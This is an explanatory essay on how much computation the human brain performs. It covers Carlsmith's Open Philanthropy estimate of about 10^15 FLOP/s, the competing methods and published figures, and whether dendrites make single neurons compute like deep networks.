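# Whether the Brain Computes Far More Than Estimated, and What AI Progress Says About It

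## What a brain's operations per second would measure

For decades, neuroscientists, computer scientists and futurists have estimated the human brain's computing power, meaning how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does. They have done so mostly to judge when machines might match people. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a web page that gathers published figures, gives a range from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second, so the highest figure is ten thousand trillion times the lowest.

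Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough. Some researchers think such figures are far too low. In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, Dettmers (2015) argued that neurons learn even when they are not firing, that proteins and local voltages process information on their own, and that neurons adjust their genes' activity to suit the current task. He estimated a total of about 10^21 operations per second. The hidden-computation hypothesis is the claim that human performance depends on far more computation than the usual counts of nerve signals suggest. Whether it is right depends on biology and on what "operations per second" measures.

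### A signal's path

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, which specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A neuron receives most of its input on its dendrites, branches that spread out from the cell body. A single long fibre, the axon, also extends from the cell body and carries the neuron's output away.

A signal begins as a change in the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane. Pumps in the membrane keep sodium, potassium and other ions (charged atoms) at different concentrations inside and outside the cell, which maintains a steady voltage. If incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon to the tips of its branches. Each tip forms a junction called a synapse with another neuron, usually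 on a dendrite, across a gap of about 20 nanometres. When the spike arrives, calcium enters the tip and can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, though sometimes none are released. The chemicals drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the second neuron, opening channels that slightly raise or lower its voltage. A neuron has thousands of synapses, and whether it fires depends on their combined effect.

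Modellers often represent the expected size of one such nudge with a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the past activity of the two neurons, some quickly and some slowly. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity, and most accounts of learning start with them. The point neuron is a model with weights and a threshold that adds up its inputs in one place and ignores the shape of the dendrites. Simulating a network of point neurons takes little computation, roughly one arithmetic operation for every spike that reaches a synapse, plus some more to decide when each neuron fires.

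Proponents of hidden computation look for it in the processes the model leaves out. Neurons also release peptides and gases, such as nitric oxide, that spread to many cells at once. Some neurons exchange current directly through electrical junctions. Dendrites may do some computing before signals reach the cell body. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, send signals of their own, and a few researchers have proposed that even blood flow plays a role in processing information.

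### Counting operations

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The quantities are so large and uncertain that usually only the power of ten matters. 10^15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and each step up in the exponent multiplies the number by ten. If an estimate of 10^15 is a thousand times too low, the true figure is 10^18, and if it is a million times too low, the true figure is 10^21. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100 graphics chip cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. At that peak rate, it would take ten chips to supply 10^15 FLOP/s and ten million to supply 10^21.

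A figure in FLOP/s for the brain describes its running compute, the number of operations per second that a system uses while performing a task. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model. For one image classifier, this was about a billion times the number needed to classify a single picture.

Besides doing arithmetic, a computer simulating a brain must hold the synaptic weights in memory and move them to the processor in time. The rate at which it can move data is its bandwidth. Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of a whole human brain, but he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the weights, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Hardware has improved a great deal since then, but *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still names memory capacity and the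 links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing power. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures communication separately, by counting how many synapses transmit a signal each second. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and bandwidth in his estimates. A machine that performs 10^15 FLOP/s may therefore be unable to do what a brain does, even if the estimate is correct and the right software exists.

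### What "equivalent to the brain" can mean

The brain does not perform FLOPs, because nothing in it stores numbers as digits and exponents. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, found the megaflop an awkward unit and suggested counting synapse operations instead. Some philosophers have doubted that the brain goes through any series of operations at all. Topper's *Is the Human Brain a Computer?* quotes Hubert Dreyfus, who compared the belief that it does to the notion that planets solve differential equations to stay in their orbits. He added that a slide rule finds a square root without any of the steps a digital computer goes through. Computer science alone cannot settle the matter. *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) defends the view in its title but concedes that the mathematical theory of computation has no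 criteria for deciding which natural objects compute.

An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s can measure how much computation a digital machine would need to match the brain, whether or not the brain itself performs FLOPs. A slide rule performs none, but one can still ask how many a digital machine would need to find the same square root. For the brain, the answer depends on what the machine has to reproduce. Carlsmith began his project expecting phrases like "the brain's FLOP/s" to have an agreed meaning, but found that people use several meanings and switch between them without noticing.

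His own choice was task performance. He defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading the description of a hard software problem and producing working code within an hour, or taking a paper submitted to *Nature* and reviewing it within a week. Consciousness counts only so far as it shows in the outputs. He estimates a number of FLOP/s sufficient for any such task that a human brain can perform.

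An amount of computation can be sufficient without being the minimum needed, which Carlsmith illustrates with a bridge. Suppose you want to know whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge across a river that already has one. If the existing bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better engineer could have managed with half. If it is made of steel, you first have to work out how many bricks can do the job of that much steel. Anyone who studies neurons to work out how much computer hardware they need faces the same problem. The question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no answer unless you explain what "equivalent" means.

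The minimum number of operations that any system would need for a task can therefore be much smaller than the number the brain uses. A person with pencil and paper might take two minutes to multiply two six-digit numbers. At 10^15 operations per second, the brain would perform about 10^17 operations in that time, while a computer needs one FLOP. Arithmetic is an extreme case, since evolution never selected for it and engineers have built circuits specifically for it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks nearly optimally and with most of its resources. If he is right, the brain uses close to the minimum number of operations for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and it would be hard to test without a theory of how efficient an algorithm can be.

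A figure may also refer to the computation needed to imitate the brain's mechanism. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, which everyday usage tends to conflate. A simulation matches a system's outputs by whatever means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

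The computation needed to simulate a brain depends mostly on the chosen level of detail. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a model of whole populations of neurons would need 10^15 FLOP/s, and a model of the random behaviour of single molecules 10^43. All their figures could be correct at once, since each is for a different model. The size of a simulation also doesn't show that its level of detail was the right one. During a public quarrel between two teams that were simulating brains on IBM supercomputers, Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* observed that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and call the result brain-like.

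Two other meanings are less common. The first is the compute used to run the first human-level machine that people manage to build or train. Forecasters would most like to know this number, but anatomy reveals the least about it. The second is the most compute an ideal programmer could get out of the brain as hardware. This definition gives the right answer for a V100, 10^14 FLOP/s, because no programmer can extract more. For a brain, it is unclear what would count as programming and what as rebuilding. AI Impacts makes a related point about communication: a computer can represent many different networks and send signals through any of them, but nobody knows how to use a brain so flexibly.

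### Two versions of the hidden-computation hypothesis

The hypothesis has two versions that are easy to confuse. The mechanism version is that accurately simulating the brain's physical workings would take thousands or millions of times more computation than estimates based on counting spikes and synapses. The performance version is that human abilities depend on this extra computation, so a machine without comparable computing power could not match them. Dettmers' list of proteins, local voltages and gene regulation bears on the mechanism version. An argument that machines are far from human ability needs the performance version, which does not follow from the mechanism version.

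A hurricane shows why. A large one, 1,000 kilometres across, contains about 10^41 molecules of air. Simulating it with just one operation per molecule per second would require 10^41 FLOP/s, and even that rate would be far too coarse to follow the molecules. Weather services model the air in large blocks instead, and still need supercomputers for their forecasts. Yet nobody could use a hurricane to sort a list or multiply two numbers. The computation needed to simulate a hurricane depends on how much is happening in it and how closely somebody wants to follow it, so it is no reason to think the hurricane itself can compute.

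Unlike a hurricane, the brain was shaped by natural selection to process information, so the molecular activity inside a neuron might be there because it helps. The hurricane example therefore refutes only the inference, and leaves open whether the brain's extra detail is useful.

Computer chips make a closer comparison, since their purpose is to compute. A V100 performs at most 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith points out that simulating the chip transistor by transistor would take many more, but the extra operations would not correspond to anything the chip can do for its user. An investigator who knew the transistors but not the design, and who estimated the chip's computing power from the FLOP/s needed to model them, would greatly overestimate it. A reader's comment under AI Impacts' list of estimates gives a simpler example. Simulating a few large molecules surrounded by a couple of thousand others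 in real time takes a powerful computer. A modest processor from the early 2000s can perfectly reproduce a Zilog Z80, an old microprocessor, though the Z80 surely does more useful computing than the molecules.

The performance version is true only if the detail that takes so many operations to simulate affects what a person can do, and no simpler calculation has the same effect. A mechanism can be essential to the brain and still be easy to simplify in a model. A neuron whose ion pumps stop will soon be unable to fire, yet a simple model replaces all the pumps with one constant, the resting voltage. Some biology may be harder to simplify. Carlsmith allows that the brain may use analogue physics, very fine timing or intricate biochemistry that living tissue carries out easily but that takes many arithmetic operations to reproduce. He thinks this is unlikely to push the requirement past 10^21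 FLOP/s, with odds of less than one in ten, but it is the most direct way the performance version could be right.

Nobody can yet say which details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues call the question unresolved and strictly empirical, and Carlsmith found that experts' opinions depended heavily on where they started. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for strong reasons to add to it, while others start with the full biological complexity and ask for strong reasons to leave anything out. The evidence is so thin that either side can keep its position for a long time. Showing that some amount of compute is enough is also usually easier than showing that nothing smaller would do, which is what the performance version claims. One working machine that matched people across their range of abilities on 10^15 FLOP/s would refute it, even if an accurate simulation of the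 brain could need a million times more.

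## How the usual estimates of about 10^15 operations per second are made

The usual figure of about 10^15 FLOP/s comes mainly from counting synapses and the spikes that reach them. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method, in which researchers decide which of the brain's working parts a model must include and add up the computation needed to model them. The functional method takes the computation used by a machine that already does the job of one brain region and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith also considers the limit method, which uses the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling of about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and, more briefly, estimates based on how much information the brain moves around.

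The mechanistic method needs a rule for what to leave out, since far more goes on inside a neuron than anyone could model. Carlsmith considers only signals between cells. What happens inside a neuron can affect a person's behaviour only by changing the signals the neuron sends, so a model that sends the right signals in response to those it receives can leave out the rest. He first encountered this idea through Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The inside of a neuron may still be complex, because a cell might do a great deal of work to settle which signal to send. Under this rule, the method has to estimate the computation needed to carry spikes across synapses, decide when each neuron fires, learn, and handle any other signalling.

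### Spikes arriving at synapses

The core of the estimate is one multiplication:

synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike = FLOP/s

Multiplying the lowest value of each input gives 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 operations per second, and multiplying the highest gives 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17. The middle of that range, in powers of ten, is 10^15.

Synapses are hard to count because they are 200 to 500 nanometres across, visible only under an electron microscope, and begin to decay soon after death. A standard textbook gives an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in total for roughly 100 billion neurons. The top of that range is probably too high, because by one count about 50 billion of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have comparatively few synapses. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace 2015,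 AI Impacts) uses 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses.

Older estimates often assumed too high a firing rate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several well-known estimates took 100 or 200 as the average. Recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and the brain's energy use suggests the low end. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how much ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, each spike uses, and how many spikes the cortex's energy supply could support. He got an average of 0.16 per second for each neuron. Even when he chose values that all tended to lower the estimated energy per spike, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body does.

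Recordings may also overstate the average firing rate, since electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. On one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that experimenters may overlook them. Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy argument and uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, though the experts he spoke to tended to assume 1 to 10. If the true average were 10, his upper figure would rise tenfold.

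The last input is the number of FLOPs per spike. For a point neuron it is about one, because a program only has to add the synaptic weight to the neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks use two FLOPs per connection, a multiplication and an addition, because their units pass on graded numbers, which are roughly comparable to firing rates. But a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so the comparison suggests fewer than two FLOPs per spike.

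The addition can also be less precise than a standard FLOP, which uses 32-bit numbers. Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in 2015 and estimated that each one holds at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Other researchers think some synapses have as few as two strengths. The neuroscientist Christof Koch suggested six or seven bits for the membrane voltage. Carlsmith guesses that eight-bit arithmetic would be enough.

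Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOPs allows for synaptic behaviour that a single addition leaves out. The channels at a synapse open and close over time, and the shape of that response can determine whether two inputs overlap enough to make the neuron fire. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs brain-inspired circuits, allowed 40 FLOPs per spike for this. Transmission is also random. A spike may have less than a 10 per cent chance of triggering neurotransmitter release at one site and more than a 90 per cent chance at another. Drawing a random number takes little computation, but Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complicated ways.

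### Paying for every spike or every millisecond

The multiplication above assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many simulations instead update every synapse at each time step. With a step of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. Even at one FLOP per update, the total is at least 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range. For a synapse that receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second, updating at every step takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as many updates as updating only when a spike arrives, although the simulated network is the same.

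The choice matters for the brain only if something happens at an idle synapse that a program cannot work out later. If a variable simply decays, a program can use the elapsed time to calculate at the next spike how far it has fallen. If many variables keep affecting one another between spikes, there may be no such shortcut. Shorter ticks would require still more updates. Neurons in an owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, and updating every synapse every ten microseconds would take 10^19 to 10^20 updates per second. But such precision may be rare, and owls may achieve it by combining many less precise inputs.

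In 2009, a team at IBM updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrived. They still estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Common AI hardware spends operations on idle connections because it multiplies whole arrays of numbers, including the zeros. Carlsmith treats this as an engineering problem that better chips could solve, and leaves it out of his figure. His estimate therefore counts only useful operations, and an ordinary graphics chip with the same advertised speed could perform far fewer of them.

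### Deciding when to fire, and learning

Models usually calculate whether each neuron fires at every time step, including the steps when it doesn't. These frequent calculations cancel out the computation saved by having thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, so working out when neurons fire takes a significant amount of computation.

The number of operations then depends on the model of the neuron. The simplest option is a rectifier, the operation in many artificial networks that passes positive totals on and turns negative ones into zero. At one FLOP every 10 milliseconds, 10^11 neurons would need 10^13 FLOP/s. Izhikevich's model, which describes a neuron with two equations, takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of different ions through the membrane, takes 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond, or about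 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Modeling each neuron with a large artificial network trained to imitate one detailed model of a cortical neuron, including its dendrites, would need about 10^21 FLOP/s.

Nobody knows which of these is detailed enough. Izhikevich showed that the simplest models, which sum inputs and fire at a threshold, cannot reproduce some ordinary behaviour, such as firing more slowly as a steady input continues. His own model can, with about the same amount of computation. In a 2012 review, Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner reported that simple models predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. However, the experimenters used cells in a dish and injected current straight into the cell body, bypassing whatever the dendrites do.

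It is also unclear how good such a score is. Carlsmith compares it to predicting the pauses, changes in volume and turns at speaking in a conversation, which someone could do without being able to produce one meaningful sentence. He still thinks a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron is more than the brain's tasks require, partly because he believes many computational neuroscientists would agree. He takes 10^17 as his upper figure. The lower figures may also be too high. Paul Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a period and then calculate all its spikes for that period at once.

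Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs for learning per spike at each synapse. Hebbian rules, the best-known models of how the activity of two neurons changes the weight between them, take perhaps three to five FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run the network, since the learning step is roughly a second pass through it in reverse. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which helps to stop new memories from overwriting old ones. Carlsmith very loosely estimates that this model multiplies the compute needed by 2 to 30.

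Some learning is too slow to add much computation. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. A rougher argument uses Lennie's energy figures, which show that more than half of the neocortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling. If computation were proportional to energy use, learning could at most double the total. Carlsmith admits that this is naive, because a process can use little energy and still take a lot of computation to simulate.

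He counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the whole estimate, and the choice between updating at each spike and updating at each time step matters more here. If a program had to update ten chemical variables at every synapse 100 times a second, at one FLOP per update, that alone would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Konrad Kording, another neuroscientist he consulted, proposed that the brain might also tune its ion channels, which greatly outnumber its synapses. There is no accepted theory of how the brain learns that would rule out such possibilities.

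Carlsmith adds nothing for other kinds of signalling, such as diffusing chemicals and glia, because he judges them slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant to tasks. His ranges for synapses, firing and learning all end at 10^17, but he did not calculate them independently. He started from one FLOP per spike and asked whether ten to a hundred times that would cover the complications he knew of.

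### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

With the functional method, researchers don't need to decide which biological details matter. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, applied it in 1988 to the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He treated the retina as a device for detecting edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. The retina sends its results to the brain along roughly a million fibres, and people can distinguish about ten separate images per second. He multiplied 10^6 fibres by 100 calculations by 10 detections per second and got 10^9 calculations per second.

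Moravec then scaled up by weight. He took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams and the brain to be about 75,000 times heavier, which he rounded to 100,000. That gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. Sarpeshkar instead put the retina's weight at 0.4 grams, which would cut the total to about 4 × 10^12. Scaling by number of neurons rather than weight gives 10^12 to 10^13, and scaling by synapses gives 10^14 to 10^15. Anders Sandberg preferred scaling by neurons because the retina and the brain differ in structure. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed.

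He also left out much of what a retina does. It can anticipate the path of a moving object, signal that an expected flash failed to appear, and adjust to large changes in brightness. More recent models are built to reproduce the spikes that retinas send in response to natural images, and they need far more computation. Stephen Baccus, co-author of one such network based on salamander retinas, told Carlsmith that it could plausibly handle 2,500 output cells using 22 billion FLOP/s, or about 10^7 per cell. Another network, trained on primate retinas, needs about 10^8 per cell. Scaling these two figures up to the whole brain gives estimates between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

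These higher figures are weak evidence for hidden computation. Most of the salamander network's computation is in its first layer, which all the cells share. In a typical experiment with 5 to 15 cells, the network uses about 2 × 10^9 operations per second per cell, roughly 200 times more than with 2,500 cells, although the biology is the same. Nor has anyone shown that a network this large is necessary. But these models cover only a narrow class of images, and the retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain and has fewer connections that loop back, so a complete model of the cortex could need more computation per neuron.

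Comparisons with the visual cortex start from programs that classify images. Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as humans and takes about 10^9 FLOPs per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. Such networks also resemble the visual cortex in some respects. One study found that a network trained only to classify images could account for about half of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex. But for about half of the 307 neurons recorded, the images explained 15 per cent or less of the total variation, so much of these cells' activity had little to do with the picture.

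To get from the classifier to the brain, Carlsmith had to guess two numbers. In his middle case, classifying images uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity, and a program that did it as well as a person would need 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. The visual cortex holds perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so 10^12 FLOP/s would match 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain, and the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. With other guesses, he got results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He calls the inputs "very made-up". To explain why better data might not help, he borrows an analogy that compares the problem to working out what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

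The exercise is still a useful check because it doesn't depend on counting spikes. To get a total well above 10^17, one would have to assume that the classifier uses only about a thousandth of the computation needed to match 1 per cent of the primary visual cortex. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that his range isn't far too low. The evidence would be weaker still with a different task, because a network that also locates the objects in a picture used about 300 times as many FLOPs per image.

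### An estimate from communication

Large computers often spend their time waiting for data, and Grace argued that the brain might have the same problem. She used a benchmark that measures traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The computer builds a network of points and links and then searches through it, and the score is the number of links it follows each second. The brain cannot run the benchmark, but its score can be estimated by counting each spike that crosses a synapse as one link followed. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the estimate is 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Sequoia, the leading supercomputer on this benchmark in 2015, scored 2.3 × 10^13.

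AI Impacts then converted the score into FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers had a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

This estimate adds little separate support for the upper part of Carlsmith's range, because it uses the same main inputs, synapses and firing rates. Its only new element is the rate for converting TEPS to FLOP/s. A trillion FLOP/s for every 1.9 billion TEPS is about 500 FLOPs per link, so the conversion assigns about 500 FLOPs to each spike, where Carlsmith assigns between 1 and 100. That ratio comes from supercomputers, which engineers build to do a lot of arithmetic. AI Impacts did not investigate whether the brain has a similar ratio.

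### The spread of published figures

Some of the estimates in the table count FLOPs, while others count "calculations" or synaptic operations, and they aren't all meant to measure the same thing. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, produced several over the years by different methods.

| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled up by size | 10^14 |
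| Merkle, 1989 | Retina, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Energy that spikes use | 2 × 10^15 |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 synapses, 10 spikes per second | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 synapses, 200 calculations per second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Models of hearing and of the cerebellum, scaled up | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 1,000 calculations per spike, to cover dendrites | 10^19 |
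| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Network of spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Concentrations of chemicals in cells | 10^25 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |
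| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10^14 synapses, 5 spikes per second, 50 FLOPs per spike | at least 6 × 10^16 |
| AI Impacts | Communication, converted to FLOP/s | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Synapses, firing and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |

Many of the figures lie between 10^14 and 10^17, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them come from multiplying the number of synapses by a firing rate and differ mainly in the inputs used. If that method leaves out something important about neurons, all of those estimates leave it out. The functional estimates depend less on this method, but they have the scaling problems described above.

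For most of their levels of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom count operations at every time step, and their estimate of 10^18 for spiking neurons may be a mistake. Carlsmith points out that the method they use elsewhere, with 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOPs each and 1,000 time steps per second, would give 10^19. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that an adequate model would lie somewhere between the spiking network and the chemical concentrations, or between 10^18 and 10^25. The participants were not a random sample, and they were considering how to emulate a brain, which may require more detail than matching its performance.

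### Reasons to go lower

Carlsmith finds the arguments that his range is too high more persuasive than the arguments that it is too low. One argument that it is too high is that single neurons may be the wrong unit to model. Neurons are noisy, and the brain often seems to use many of them to represent one quantity. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. A program running on reliable hardware might compute those ten quantities without simulating each neuron, though Carlsmith did not have time to work out how much computation this would save.

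The mechanistic method overestimates how much computation computer chips do, which is another reason to think its estimate for the brain may be too high. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and ticks about 10^9 times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can do. When programmers simulated the 6502, a 1970s processor, transistor by transistor, the simulation ran at a thousandth of the processor's original speed on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster. Nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor or more like a useful unit of arithmetic, so we can't assume the brain estimate is off by the same factor. The estimate could also be too low, if a model built from synapses and spikes turned out not to work.

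Even without such arguments, lower inputs reduce the estimate. Grace's synapse count and Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second give between 3 and 5 × 10^13 spikes arriving at synapses each second, assuming that the rest of the brain fires as rarely as the cortex. At one FLOP per spike, the total is below the peak speed of a single GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that can do about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. But the card reaches that peak only on dense arrays of numbers, and brain activity is sparse, so the comparison is little evidence that the card could run a brain-like program at full speed. One could also divide the estimate by another hundred, on the ground that a programmer who understood the brain's methods would write them directly for the chip instead of imitating neurons. Some reduction for this reason is plausible, but the factor of a hundred is a guess.

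Leaving out parts of the brain is a harder way to reduce the computation required. The cerebellum holds about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, and a very few people are born without one, with only mild effects on their intelligence. But it accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and less than a tenth of its energy use, and people who lack it often have trouble with movement. A machine that must match every human skill, including surgery and calligraphy, would probably need to do the cerebellum's work too.

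### How far Carlsmith trusts the result

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required below 10 per cent. These odds are degrees of personal confidence, not the result of a statistical calculation, and they rely heavily on experts' judgement. He acknowledges that his own training is in philosophy and that he did not try to find a representative group of experts. He found some through professional and social connections, or through recommendations from others he had already interviewed, and he suspects that the way he found experts favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

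Many of the experts told Carlsmith that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling, from the assumptions people were trained in, or from wanting their research to be important or feasible. Several were agnostic or open to much higher numbers. Carlsmith was also surprised at how shaky some basic facts were. For example, neuroscientists had long accepted that the brain has ten glial cells for every neuron, until better counts showed a ratio of about one to one.

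## Whether a single neuron computes like a network

Carlsmith's upper figure for the compute needed to decide when neurons fire is 10^17 FLOP/s, but giving every neuron its own large artificial network, trained to imitate a detailed model of a cortical cell, would take about 10^21. Such a network has to reproduce the effects of dendrites, which a point-neuron model ignores and which Carlsmith thinks are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much compute firing decisions need. If each dendritic branch computes its own result before passing it on, one neuron may compute as much as a small network, and counting one operation per spike would miss most of that computation.

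### How dendrites combine their inputs

A point neuron only adds its inputs, so ten inputs have ten times the effect of one, wherever on the cell they arrive. A real dendrite is a thin, leaky cable, and inputs to it don't simply add, even without any special channels. Two inputs close together on a branch have less than their summed effect, because each reduces the voltage difference that drives current through the other. Inputs on separate branches interfere much less.

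Other departures depend on channels that open when the voltage rises. If many inputs reach a short stretch of dendrite within a few milliseconds, sodium channels there can open and set off a local spike, a pulse like the one in the axon that may die out before it reaches the cell body. Layer 5 pyramidal cells, large neurons in the cortex, also produce long-lasting calcium spikes high up on their main dendrite. Spikes also travel from the cell body back into the dendrites, and one that coincides with certain inputs there can trigger a burst of firing.

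NMDA receptors bind the neurotransmitter glutamate, but a magnesium ion blocks their channel until the voltage of the surrounding membrane rises. Active synapses nearby raise that voltage, so a synapse with these receptors has a larger effect when its neighbours are active. The current through the receptors lasts for tens of milliseconds, so inputs can reinforce one another without arriving together.

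With such mechanisms, a cell can compute functions that no point neuron can. The textbook example is exclusive-or, which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both. A point neuron cannot do this with any choice of weights, because two inputs that each push it past its threshold will also do so together. The review article *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes dendritic calcium channels that make exclusive-or possible, because their spikes are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold for triggering them and smaller when it is stronger.

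Complex dendrites do not necessarily take much arithmetic to model. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel approximated a detailed model of a pyramidal cell with a two-layer network, using one layer for the dendritic branches and one for the cell body. It explained 94 per cent of the variation in the cell's average firing rate, compared with 82 per cent for a single-layer network. This suggests that dendrites matter, but that a small addition to the point neuron captures most of what they do.

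### Seven layers for one cell

An average rate is easier to predict than the timing of each spike. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to predict a simulated neuron's spikes to the millisecond from its recent input. The simulation modeled a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat, with 12 kinds of ion channel and thousands of equations. They fed it random spikes, as many as it would receive from 8,000 excitatory synapses active once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones active four times a second.

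The researchers first tried the method on a point neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. None of the many fully connected networks they tried fit the layer 5 cell well, but a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every moment in time, did. It had seven layers of 128 channels each and explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage at the cell body. Its spike predictions had an AUC of 0.991, meaning a 99.1 per cent chance of scoring a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random one without. Guessing would get 0.5. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the version published in the journal *Neuron*, gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

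When the researchers removed the NMDA currents, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units fitted the cell equally well. The cell kept its branching shape and calcium spikes, so the need for depth came mainly from the NMDA receptors. That need also seems to require a whole dendritic tree. Four hidden units were enough for a single branch with nine NMDA synapses, taken from a model of a mouse cell, even though the branch's response depends on whether its synapses fire in order towards the cell body or away from it.

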